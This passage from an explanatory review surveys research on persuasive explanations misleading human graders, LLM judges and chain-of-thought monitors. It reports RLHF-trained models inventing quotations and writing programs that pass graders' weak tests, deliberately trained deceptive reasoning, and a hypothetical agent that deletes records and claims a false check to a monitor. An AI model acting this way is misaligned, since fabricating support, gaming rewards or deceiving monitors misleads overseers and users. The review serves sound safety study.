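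| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Explanation arguing for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw R1's full reasoning judged answers as accurately as people who saw the two-sided explanation (60.4% in both groups). Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who saw the reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. The researchers draw a sharper contrast than these figures support when they conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

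The paper's own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47%, although the paper's introduction says that reasoning and explanations increased false trust. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even a ten-point gap between two groups could be due to chance. The results suggest that most of the explanations made these people more willing to accept an answer, and that most of the extra answers they accepted were right.

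Explanations did even less for people who could probably work out the answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test and asked them to judge answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight bare answers and eight with the model's justification. The students judged 127 of the 152 bare answers correctly (83.6%) and 123 of the 152 with justifications (80.9%), so the justifications made no detectable difference.

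People who only glance at an answer are less able to judge it. In *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 people had 30 seconds to decide whether they trusted each response. Some responses came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to reach wrong answers through normal-looking reasoning. People trusted these almost as often as ordinary responses. When another method left nonsense phrases in the reasoning, trust was more than 25 points lower on average.

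These people were instructed not to verify the steps and to judge whether the reasoning looked plausible at first glance. The result therefore shows that a wrong answer can look just like an ordinary one, but not how often someone looking for mistakes would miss them.

### Confident wording and argument style

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of an explanation separately from its content. They had 800 online workers each read one explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured situation. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had added an error to the others. They also set the tone at random, using words like "might" to sound hedged and "definitely" or "without doubt" to sound confident. The workers said whether the explanation contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgment and whether they would trust the system to make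 similar ones.

Confident wording lowered a worker's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, so someone who would have reported an error half the time would report one about 38% of the time. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so the confident tone made people less critical without making them feel more convinced.

The main analysis gives one figure for tone across sound and flawed explanations. That figure doesn't show whether confident wording hid real errors (a loss of discriminability) or made people report fewer errors of any kind, including ones that weren't there (a change in the decision criterion).

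Whether workers noticed an error depended more on its type than on the explanation's tone. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. People evidently have trouble noticing missing steps, as the LLM judges in the previous section did. A claimed check with no work behind it is also a missing step, and may be hard to notice for the same reason.

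Workers who agreed with the moral judgment also reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less critical. But the workers answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may equally have made them agree less.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) usefully complements research on moral judgments, which have no answer key, because it used detective stories with known culprits. In the study, 369 people read debates about the stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. They did this equally often for the true and the false accusation.

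On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). For example, a reader with a 60% chance of naming the culprit in an ordinary debate would have about a 69% chance if the rewriting favoured the true accusation and about a 51% chance if it favoured the false one.

Jargon is the style most like an unverified check, because it makes an argument sound expert without adding support. It moved verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single style. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points, but the longer arguments also included one more supporting reason.

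Before showing the rewritten debates to human graders, the researchers tested each one on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. Jargon may therefore have a smaller effect in an average debate than in the ones they selected. RLHF makes a similar selection on a much larger scale, since it reinforces whatever earns the model a higher score.

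### How training for approval can produce persuasion

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: the training reward (an automatic stand-in for human approval), the human reward (approval by people with limited time) and the true reward (correctness). RLHF directly optimises only the training reward, and its effect on the other two depends on how the model raises its training reward.

The model can raise all three rewards by getting more answers right. It can also exploit a weakness that only the training reward has, as when a process reward model gave top scores to a single opening sentence. A person would reject that output, so the human reward would fall and the developers would notice.

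The language model can also exploit a weakness that the reward model shares with human graders, which is harder for developers to notice. Suppose busy graders approve 40% of wrong sums shown alone and 60% of wrong sums shown with a second calculation. A reward model trained on their verdicts will tend to score sums higher when they come with a second calculation, so the language model will learn to add one every time. The graders will then approve 60% of wrong sums instead of 40%, even though the sums are no better and the graders are no more careless.

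Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. It is harder to learn than fooling a reward model, because the model being trained never interacts with the human graders, and whatever it learns from the training reward has to work on them too. If it does, approval should rise more than correctness, and graders should accept a larger share of the wrong answers.

### The experiment

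The researchers tested this prediction on the reading and programming tasks described earlier. The reading questions are about long stories and come from the QuALITY dataset, and the programming problems come from the APPS dataset. Each reward had a concrete meaning in both tasks.

| Reward | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | The choice matches the answer chosen by several readers without a time limit | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
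| Human reward | A grader approves after at most 3 minutes | A grader approves after at most 10 minutes |
| Training reward | The score of one of two reward models | The program passes the two easiest tests |

One QuALITY reward model was task-specific, trained on ratings that people gave, without a time limit, to arguments about such stories. The other was general, trained on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

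APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers found that graders wrote 2.4 simple tests on average when checking programs, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two tests that were easiest for the untrained model. This reward imitated the graders well, with a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two graders. A grader's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness.

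The language models were Llama 2 for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder for APPS, both with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Graders judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded answers to QuALITY questions, and ten students with programming experience graded APPS solutions. The researchers had recruited 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, but after a trial round they dropped those who made too many mistakes, simply agreed with the model or were careless. Graders earned more for correct verdicts. The experiment therefore tested fairly capable people with a reason to try.

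### What changed after training

Training made the outputs more convincing in all three set-ups. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 points with the general one and 14.3 points on APPS, while correctness barely improved.

| Set-up | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Incorrect verdicts, before → after | Incorrect verdicts if graders had only become more lenient |
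|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | about 44% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | about 43% |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | about 38% |

The false positive rate, shown in the second column, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. On QuALITY, graders now accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of all their verdicts were incorrect, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

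The last column is an estimate that isn't in the paper. It keeps the graders' discriminability at its level before training and lowers their decision criterion until the false positive rate matches the one after training. It assumes that half of the QuALITY answers and 35% of the programs were right. The actual error rates are higher than the estimates in every row, which suggests that the trained models' outputs were also harder to judge. For QuALITY with the general reward, the gap is only about five points, which the rough assumptions could explain.

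Between 71% and 90% of the graders, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few unusually gullible graders don't explain the average. Graders used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the errors either.

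### Invented quotations and programs that pass simple tests

One QuALITY question asked what could happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, and defended it with general remarks. After RLHF, it chose the same answer but defended it with made-up quotations from the article that included named researchers and figures in the billions. The grader agreed and wrote that the statement and statistics showed the answer was correct, even though the figures were about national economies, not publishers' income.

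This is fabricated support, and it persuaded the grader even though the grader had the article. Checking whether a quotation appears in a 5,000-token text takes up much of three minutes. The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but graders could dismiss some of it without looking anything up because it was irrelevant or made no sense.

The trained model also got better at choosing real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. A grader who looked up those passages would find them, much as the LLM judges in an earlier section found genuine excerpts that matched a wrong value. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it began one argument by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which revealed the mistake.

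On APPS, the models' programs misled graders without any written argument. The graders ran real tests, but the tests were inadequate. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while after RLHF they could pass all three to five. One grader was certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled branching, so graders relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that graders often looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list.

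A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, didn't catch the wrong programs either. Earlier researchers had built one for a model deliberately trained to write faulty code when given a trigger, and it scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's programs. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss wrong answers that became persuasive as a side effect of training.

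### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward to test whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more persuasive regardless of the reward. If it did, changing the reward wouldn't help. On QuALITY, the model earned a reward only for the right answer, and on APPS only for passing every test. People then graded the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

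This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On APPS, the graders' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

On QuALITY, though, the two kinds of training also differed in how they treated the argument. The true reward ignored it, so the model wasn't trained to make it convincing. Its arguments stayed weak, and graders often chose "unsure". We can't tell from this comparison what would happen if developers rewarded correct answers and persuasive arguments together.

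### Was this ordinary RLHF?

The main dispute is whether the training resembled what developers do in practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems with the QuALITY experiments that the original paper doesn't mention.

First, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480 before giving them to the language model in training. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it labeled about 86–88% of the examples as insufficient.

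Second, the reward models never received the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response. The language model thus had to guess most of the answers, and the reward model could score the argument only on how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

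They then gave the full stories to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Learning to answer correctly seems to earn more reward than learning to sound correct when the training reward and the language model both have access to the evidence.

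The critics attribute the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, entirely to the missing text. But when they kept Llama 3.1 and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing and did not fall during training. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

They also didn't repeat the human grading, so we don't know how persuasive the improved model's remaining wrong answers were. In the worst case, graders would accept 70% of them, as they did in the original experiment. Even then, accepted wrong answers would make up about 20% of all answers (70% of the 28% that were wrong). For the original model before RLHF, that share was about 23% (46.7% of the roughly half that were wrong). So graders could accept a larger share of the wrong answers than they did before RLHF and still accept slightly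 fewer wrong answers overall.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on them in full. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

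The second point has some merit, because rushed graders do approve claims they haven't checked. But the reply doesn't show that the effect arises from standard training. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would normally let it read them. The QuALITY results are best read as showing what happens when a model usually can't find the right answer and its training reward can't be used to identify one. Developers may well face both problems on very hard tasks, but the combination isn't typical of RLHF.

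The critics found less wrong with the APPS experiment. The code had cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The training reward is a bigger reason for caution, because a program earned full marks for passing two easy tests, so a model that learned to pass easy tests did what its developers had asked. The experiment's main contribution is showing that the same programs also got past people who chose their own tests.

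### Later evidence and what remains untested

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with people. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they used LLM judges as graders. They followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its stages of training and looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that a judge had accepted when it saw only the answer. When judges also saw the model's justification, they rejected 72% of these wrong answers at the stage before preference training, but only 60% after it. Because the problems and the training process were ordinary, this is useful support for the idea that preference training can make errors harder to spot.

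*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. Unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test set about marketplaces. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether anyone accepted more wrong answers.

The time limits are another reason for caution about Wen and colleagues' figures, since graders with an hour per question would surely have caught many of the invented quotations. But in a global survey cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Three minutes of careful checking may be more scrutiny than most answers get at work, though a developer could pay for much more.

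It is also hard to say how the result would change with the much larger models of 2026. They are right more often, so graders would have fewer wrong answers to accept, but those wrong answers may be more convincing. In the experiment on factual questions described earlier, every LLM judge accepted more wrong answers when a stronger model had written the reasoning.

The largest gap in the evidence on claimed checks is that Wen and colleagues compared whole outputs. The two versions of a QuALITY argument could differ in quotations, consistency and wording all at once. Their examples point mainly to fabricated support, and on APPS graders had only a program to judge. The rise of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate therefore can't be attributed to phrases like "let me double-check". Park and colleagues' result on tone suggests that such phrases could make people less critical, but sounding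 confident is different from claiming to have checked, and a phrase that admits to second thoughts might prompt a reader to look again.

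## Ways to make graders harder to persuade

Developers can warn a judge about persuasive text, hide that text, let the judge reason for longer, make it solve the problem first, retrain it or give it facts it lacks. Researchers have tested all of these remedies on LLM judges, with mixed results. To assess a remedy, we need to count both the wrong answers the judge still accepts and the right answers it newly rejects, because a judge that rejected everything would accept no wrong answers.

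### Stricter judges and better judges

Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations make judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also tried adding one sentence to the judges' instructions, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers. The effect was most striking for Gemma 3-12B. When shown persuasive explanations, it rejected 25.8% of the wrong answers without the added sentence and 48.5% with it.

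But Gemma 3-12B also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. Its discriminability (*d′*) stayed at 0.64, so it had only become stricter.

A stricter judge is still useful when most answers are wrong. These rates would raise Gemma's accuracy from 39% to 54% if 20% of the answers were right, but lower it from 77% to 70% if 80% were right. A developer could probably get a similar shift without a new instruction, for example by accepting only answers the judge calls "definitely correct".

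The averages over ten judges follow the same pattern. The values of *d′* in the table are calculated from the average rates.

| What the judges saw and were told | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.8% | 22.5% | 0.51 |
| Persuasive explanation, no extra instruction | 75.6% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
| "Be conservative about accepting" | 69.6% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
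| "Work out your own answer first" | 72.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| "The explanation may bias you" | 74.7% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| "The explanation may be persuasive" | 74.8% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| "Summarise the explanation first" | 75.8% | 11.8% | 0.49 |

The two warnings and the summary hardly changed the judges' verdicts. The other two instructions made the judges somewhat stricter, but no instruction changed discriminability by more than 0.04.

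The paper's summary makes the two strongest instructions look more effective than they were by mixing two baselines. It reports that they increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% and the acceptance of right answers by 11% and 12%. The rejection figures are relative to judges who saw the explanations without an extra instruction, but the acceptance figures are relative to judges who saw no explanation. Compared with the first group on both measures, the instructions raised the rejection of wrong answers by 6 and 3 percentage points and lowered the acceptance of right answers by 3 and 2 points.

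One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may have improved when it had to work out its own answer. It rejected 37.4% of the wrong answers, up from 30.8%, and 5.4% of the right answers, up from 5.2%. The gain is about six of the 96 wrong answers, so it could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to test a remedy on the judge that will use it.

Hiding the explanation altogether also mainly makes the judges stricter. Without explanations, they accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected twice as many right ones, as the first two rows show. Hiding the honest reasoning of web agents had a similar drawback, as described earlier.

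### Warning the judge

*Gaming the Judge* tested a more detailed warning, with instructions not to trust the agent's reasoning and to base the verdict on the user's goal, the agent's actions and the screenshots. The warning reduced the harm from invented progress but did not eliminate it for any judge.

| Judge | Rise in false positive rate, standard instructions | Rise with the warning |
|---|---|---|
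| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The researchers also had judges list a task's key requirements before assessing the run. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

The warning and the removal of the reasoning both reduced, by up to 30–40% in relative terms, the share of correct "failure" verdicts that manipulated reasoning overturned. But the share of successful runs that the judges accepted also fell, by 10 to 20 percentage points. The judges that accepted the fewest failed runs also accepted the fewest successful ones. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly change how strict the judges are, which fits the results of Cai and colleagues.

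Strictness can't explain every result, because in some experiments the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Wang and colleagues tried two prompts in THEATER, their benchmark of fake reasoning. They warned the judge about common fallacies in one prompt and asked it to reflect on its own judgment in the other.

On chemistry questions where a passage of false argument or fake reflection supported the wrong answer, these prompts raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points for standard models and 2 to 6 points for reasoning models. The answers were in random order, so the judges did choose the right one more often. But the passages had lowered standard models' accuracy by at least 35 points, so the prompts recovered at most about a quarter of that loss.

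The prompts also raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on chemistry questions where neutral phrases like "let me think" separated the answers. That result is harder to interpret because the wrong answer always came second in those tests, so any prompt that made judges favour the first answer would have raised accuracy.

On Truthy-DPO, where judges choose the better of two written responses, the prompts often made judges perform worse. Reasoning models lost up to 8 points. For standard models, the paper gives the largest loss as 4 points in one passage and 12 in another. Performance may have fallen because judges have less evidence to judge by with such pairs than with factual questions.

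### Voting and longer reasoning

A developer can also have a judge assess the same answer many times and take the majority verdict. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o's false positive rate under invented progress rose by nearly 93% with four judgments and by about 84% with 32. These are probably relative increases, since 93% is close to GPT-4o's relative increase elsewhere in the paper. If the rate started at its usual 29%, using 32 judgments instead of four would have reduced the rise from about 27 percentage points to 24.

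Voting helps so little because it only cancels out errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If a judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine independent judgments will accept it only 10% of the time. But if persuasive text raises that chance to 70%, the majority will accept it 90% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also found small gains from voting on ordinary pairs of responses. For their largest judge, Qwen 3 4B, voting tripled the computation required and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the type of task.

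Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. When its reasoning limit rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the effect of invented progress on its false positive rate fell from about 36% to 22%. These figures are again probably relative, which would mean a drop from roughly 6 percentage points to 3.5. The effect of confident wording halved once the limit reached 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but raising it further helped less.

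A judge can be swayed less by explanations and still give wrong answers higher ratings. Cai and colleagues found this when they had six open models reason step by step before giving a verdict. Plain explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100 with reasoning, compared with 14.1 without it. But reasoning also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation. As a result, wrong answers with explanations averaged 73.4 when the judges reasoned first and 69.6 when they didn't.

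### Are reasoning models harder to fool?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust judges than standard models. When a neutral phrase appeared between two answers, standard models kept their original verdict about 10 percentage points more often, on average, than reasoning models did.

Jayarao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by testing three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. The table shows how often Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter.

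| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the responses was swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A note said that 90% of people preferred one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A note named the author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| The worse response was made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

None of these changes imitates reasoning, so the study doesn't test the phrases in THEATER's main comparison. The note about 90% of people is close to THEATER's bare assertion that experts or most people favour the wrong answer. When given that assertion, THEATER's reasoning models were more accurate than its standard models on chemistry but less accurate on Truthy-DPO. With the note added, reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's consistency by 11 points on reasoning problems but by only 1 to 5 points on chat responses. Both studies therefore suggest that reasoning protects a judge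 best when the judge can work out the answer.

The choice of models matters too. Jayarao and colleagues tested the same models with and without reasoning, and reasoning made their judges about 10 points more accurate. THEATER mostly compared separately trained models, and its reasoning models were no more accurate than its standard ones on Truthy-DPO and chemistry, even without misleading passages. THEATER's reasoning models may have been easier to sway because of how their developers trained them, not because they reason.

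Part of THEATER's gap may also come from guessing. On history questions with no added phrase, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the right answer 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A judge that is guessing will often change its verdict when asked again, whatever the phrase says. This one kept only 62% of its verdicts. The gap was much smaller for stronger models, with the full DeepSeek-R1 keeping 91% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3 keeping 95%. Some of the figures also conflict. OpenAI's o1 reportedly kept 96% of its verdicts while its accuracy fell by 6 points, which is impossible if both figures describe the same 100 two-way choices.

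Turning on reasoning is therefore a sensible default for judges that support it, but we don't yet know how well it protects them against text that sounds like reasoning.

### Solving the problem before seeing the answer

A judge that has already solved the problem can compare answers instead of relying on the text around them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) studies a strict version of this. The judge commits to its own answer after seeing only the question, then accepts the other model's answer only if the two match.

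Judges appear to be much harder to persuade if they commit to their own answer before seeing the one they are grading. Gozel cites results from Zhou in which a judge that reasoned step by step with the answer in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while a judge that committed to its own answer first accepted 1.2%. This may explain why telling judges to "work out your own answer first" helped so little in the study by Cai and colleagues, whose judges could already see the answer and the explanation.

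Gozel checked 24 default judge set-ups from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none used the strict version, in which the judge commits first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer in view. Those nine prompts share a typo, which shows that they all derive from one original.

Gozel then ran a search for programs that score well. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from tests that the search could use and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

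One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. Many programs also merged intervals that don't touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. A second task was to read durations written as text.

The table counts the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, for two runs of each kind.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that committed first |
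|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

Committing first solved the problem on the interval task but made it worse on the duration task. The judge's own solution for durations wrongly accepted badly formed text, so programs with the same fault looked correct. One run ended with programs whose scores averaged 0.99 but which passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. Both duration runs with the ordinary judge had ended with fully correct programs.

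A simple model shows when this can happen. Suppose the judge solves a share *q* of the problems, and when it fails, it has a probability *m* of making the same mistake as the answer under review. Then

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) = q, \qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}) = (1-q)\,m.$$

A judge that solves 80% of the problems and shares half of the mistakes accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it solves 20%, it accepts 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its approval is evidence that an answer is wrong. Using the same model as writer and judge probably raises *m*, because models in the medical image study described earlier usually repeated their own errors when they solved a question again.

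Gozel recommends checking in advance whether the judge can solve the tasks, and doing so cost only pennies here. Neither Opus 4.8 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task in three attempts. Haiku solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only four faulty programs on that task.

Opus 4.8, however, solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. Committing first worked perfectly on that task because the judge happened to commit to a correct solution, which we would not have expected from these attempts. The experiment covers only four small tasks, and two were too easy to show a difference. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders. The program counts don't show how many correct programs the judge newly rejected.

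### Training on bad examples

Zhao and colleagues found that many judges approve near-empty responses, and they trained a judge to reject them. They had a model write reasoned answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. A judge trained on both the fragments and ordinary examples accepted almost no near-empty responses and still agreed closely with GPT-4o on ordinary ones.

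This works well against that weakness. But the fragments contain no final answer, so the judge can succeed by learning to reject any response without one. That rule wouldn't help it reject 47 + 38 + 26 = 101 followed by "let me double-check that", which does contain an answer.

If a judge is trained on wrong answers with claimed checks, the training set should also include right answers with claimed checks, ideally in the proportions found in the output the judge will grade. Otherwise, the judge would learn to treat such claims as a sign of error and would reject right answers that contain them.

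### Giving the judge the missing facts

A judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer because the evidence it sees is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a historical archive. For one year, 4,772 documents matched, but the search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported "Searched the FULL text" when it had read only the first million characters. This message is an unverified check written by a tool, and a judge that sees only the tool's output has no reason to doubt it.

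Jeffries collected 46 false answers that agents had written after reading such output. Two judges assessed each answer, with or without the missing facts. The judges were asked either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct.

| Question | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

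Judges rejected the answers every time only when they were both given the facts and asked about correctness. Asking about correctness without giving the facts didn't help, because nothing in the output contradicted the answer. When judges had the facts but weren't asked about correctness, many still called the answers supported, perhaps because the tool output did support them.

This is the largest improvement in this section, but it was measured only on selected false answers. A judge that rejected everything once it saw extra facts would also have scored zero, so we don't know how many right answers the combination would reject. Jeffries also supplied facts already known to be true, whereas a developer would have to find them.

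It may be easier to correct what the tool reports. Jeffries rewrote the tools' messages to state limits, totals and estimates clearly, then showed judges false answers written for the test. The judges accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the original messages and in none with the new ones. With the new messages, the share of agents' answers with an unsupported claim about search coverage also fell from 100% to 8%, and the share with one about result totals fell from 62% to zero. Some of the improvement may come from instructions in the new messages, such as one not to tell the user that a term is absent.

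Agents confused document numbers with numbers for scanned pages, and clearer wording only reduced the error rate from 100% to 94%. Jeffries recommends that the software itself check which kind of number it receives.

To find misleading messages, Jeffries asked two coding agents to compare what each tool reported with what its code did. They found both of the known faults that were still present and twelve more. The same request turned up faults in two popular open-source agent systems, and the maintainers of one have accepted a fix. Jeffries already knew the original system's faults when writing the request, so the result doesn't show how many faults a request written without that knowledge would miss.

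Software can also check some steps in an answer. A calculator, for instance, would show that 26 + 38 = 54 in the earlier example is false, however convincing the rest of the answer is. For more complex steps, someone first has to translate the text into a form that a program can check, and the translation can go wrong, as in the Lean example from Eigner and colleagues.

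## What this means for monitoring chains of thought

Developers can use a monitor, usually another language model, to check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of misbehaviour. Like an LLM judge, a monitor reads text from the system it is assessing. If a plausible explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer, a monitor might also fail to flag a harmful action that comes with a plausible justification.

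But a monitor isn't looking for a right answer, and the reasoning it reads can expose misbehaviour as well as excuse it.

### What a monitor looks for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes an automated system that reads a model's reasoning along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

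Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space by deleting only temporary files, and the agent deletes a folder of customer records. A judge that checks only whether the agent freed enough space could correctly approve the run, but a monitor has to detect that the agent broke its instructions.

The monitor may not be able to tell from the delete command alone what was in the folder. It could easily catch the problem if the agent had written "these are customer records, but deleting them is quickest", but it might let the deletion pass if the agent had written "I checked, and these are all temporary files". That second statement is an unverified check used to justify an action instead of an answer.

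Misbehavior is often explicit in a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

A monitor's most dangerous mistake is missing misbehaviour. Research on monitoring usually calls this a false negative, because a "positive" is an alarm. It corresponds to a judge's false positive, which is accepting a wrong answer.

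False alarms can matter less for a monitor than for a judge. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms is still useful if developers can easily have the model try again. An instruction that makes a grader stricter, but no better at telling good work from bad, may therefore help a monitor more than a judge. But misbehaviour is usually rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad and a monitor flags 5% of the good ones, it raises about 500 false alarms, which is too many if a person has to read each one.

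### From persuadable judges to persuadable monitors

The argument that persuasive text will also mislead monitors has four steps, and the experiments on judges support them unequally.

1. LLM judges accept more wrong answers when the text around an answer supports it. The experiments show this for most of the judges they tested.
2. Language models used as monitors respond to such text in the same way. This is likely, because developers can use the same models for both jobs. But a monitor's instructions tell it to look for misbehaviour, which may make it more suspicious.
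3. Models write persuasive justifications in their chains of thought of their own accord. Most of the experiments on judges can't show this, because the researchers wrote the persuasive text or had a model write it.
4. The justifications hide more misbehaviour than the rest of the reasoning reveals. Testing this requires the same monitor to assess the same actions with and without the reasoning.

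Showing a monitor the model's reasoning can help it catch more bad actions overall, even if the reasoning sometimes misleads it. In an invented example, a monitor that sees only the actions catches 60 of 100 bad ones. When it also sees the reasoning, it catches 25 more because the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, but it misses 10 that it had caught before because it accepts a justification for them. Its total rises from 60 to 75.

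### Why written reasoning may stay informative

Some tasks take more steps than a model can complete without writing anything down. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information through a fixed series of layers for each token. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The model must therefore write down intermediate results in any long enough series of dependent steps. People can usually understand that text, because models learned to write from human language.

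This argument implies only that some of the reasoning will be written down. Korbak and colleagues accept that the incriminating part might be left out, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

The argument also doesn't rule out false justifications. An agent may need written notes to navigate an unfamiliar computer network, but it doesn't need to write that it has permission to be there. A monitor can therefore trust the steps an agent had to write down more than the reasons it gives for taking them.

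Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to. This habit helps monitors, but further training could easily weaken it.

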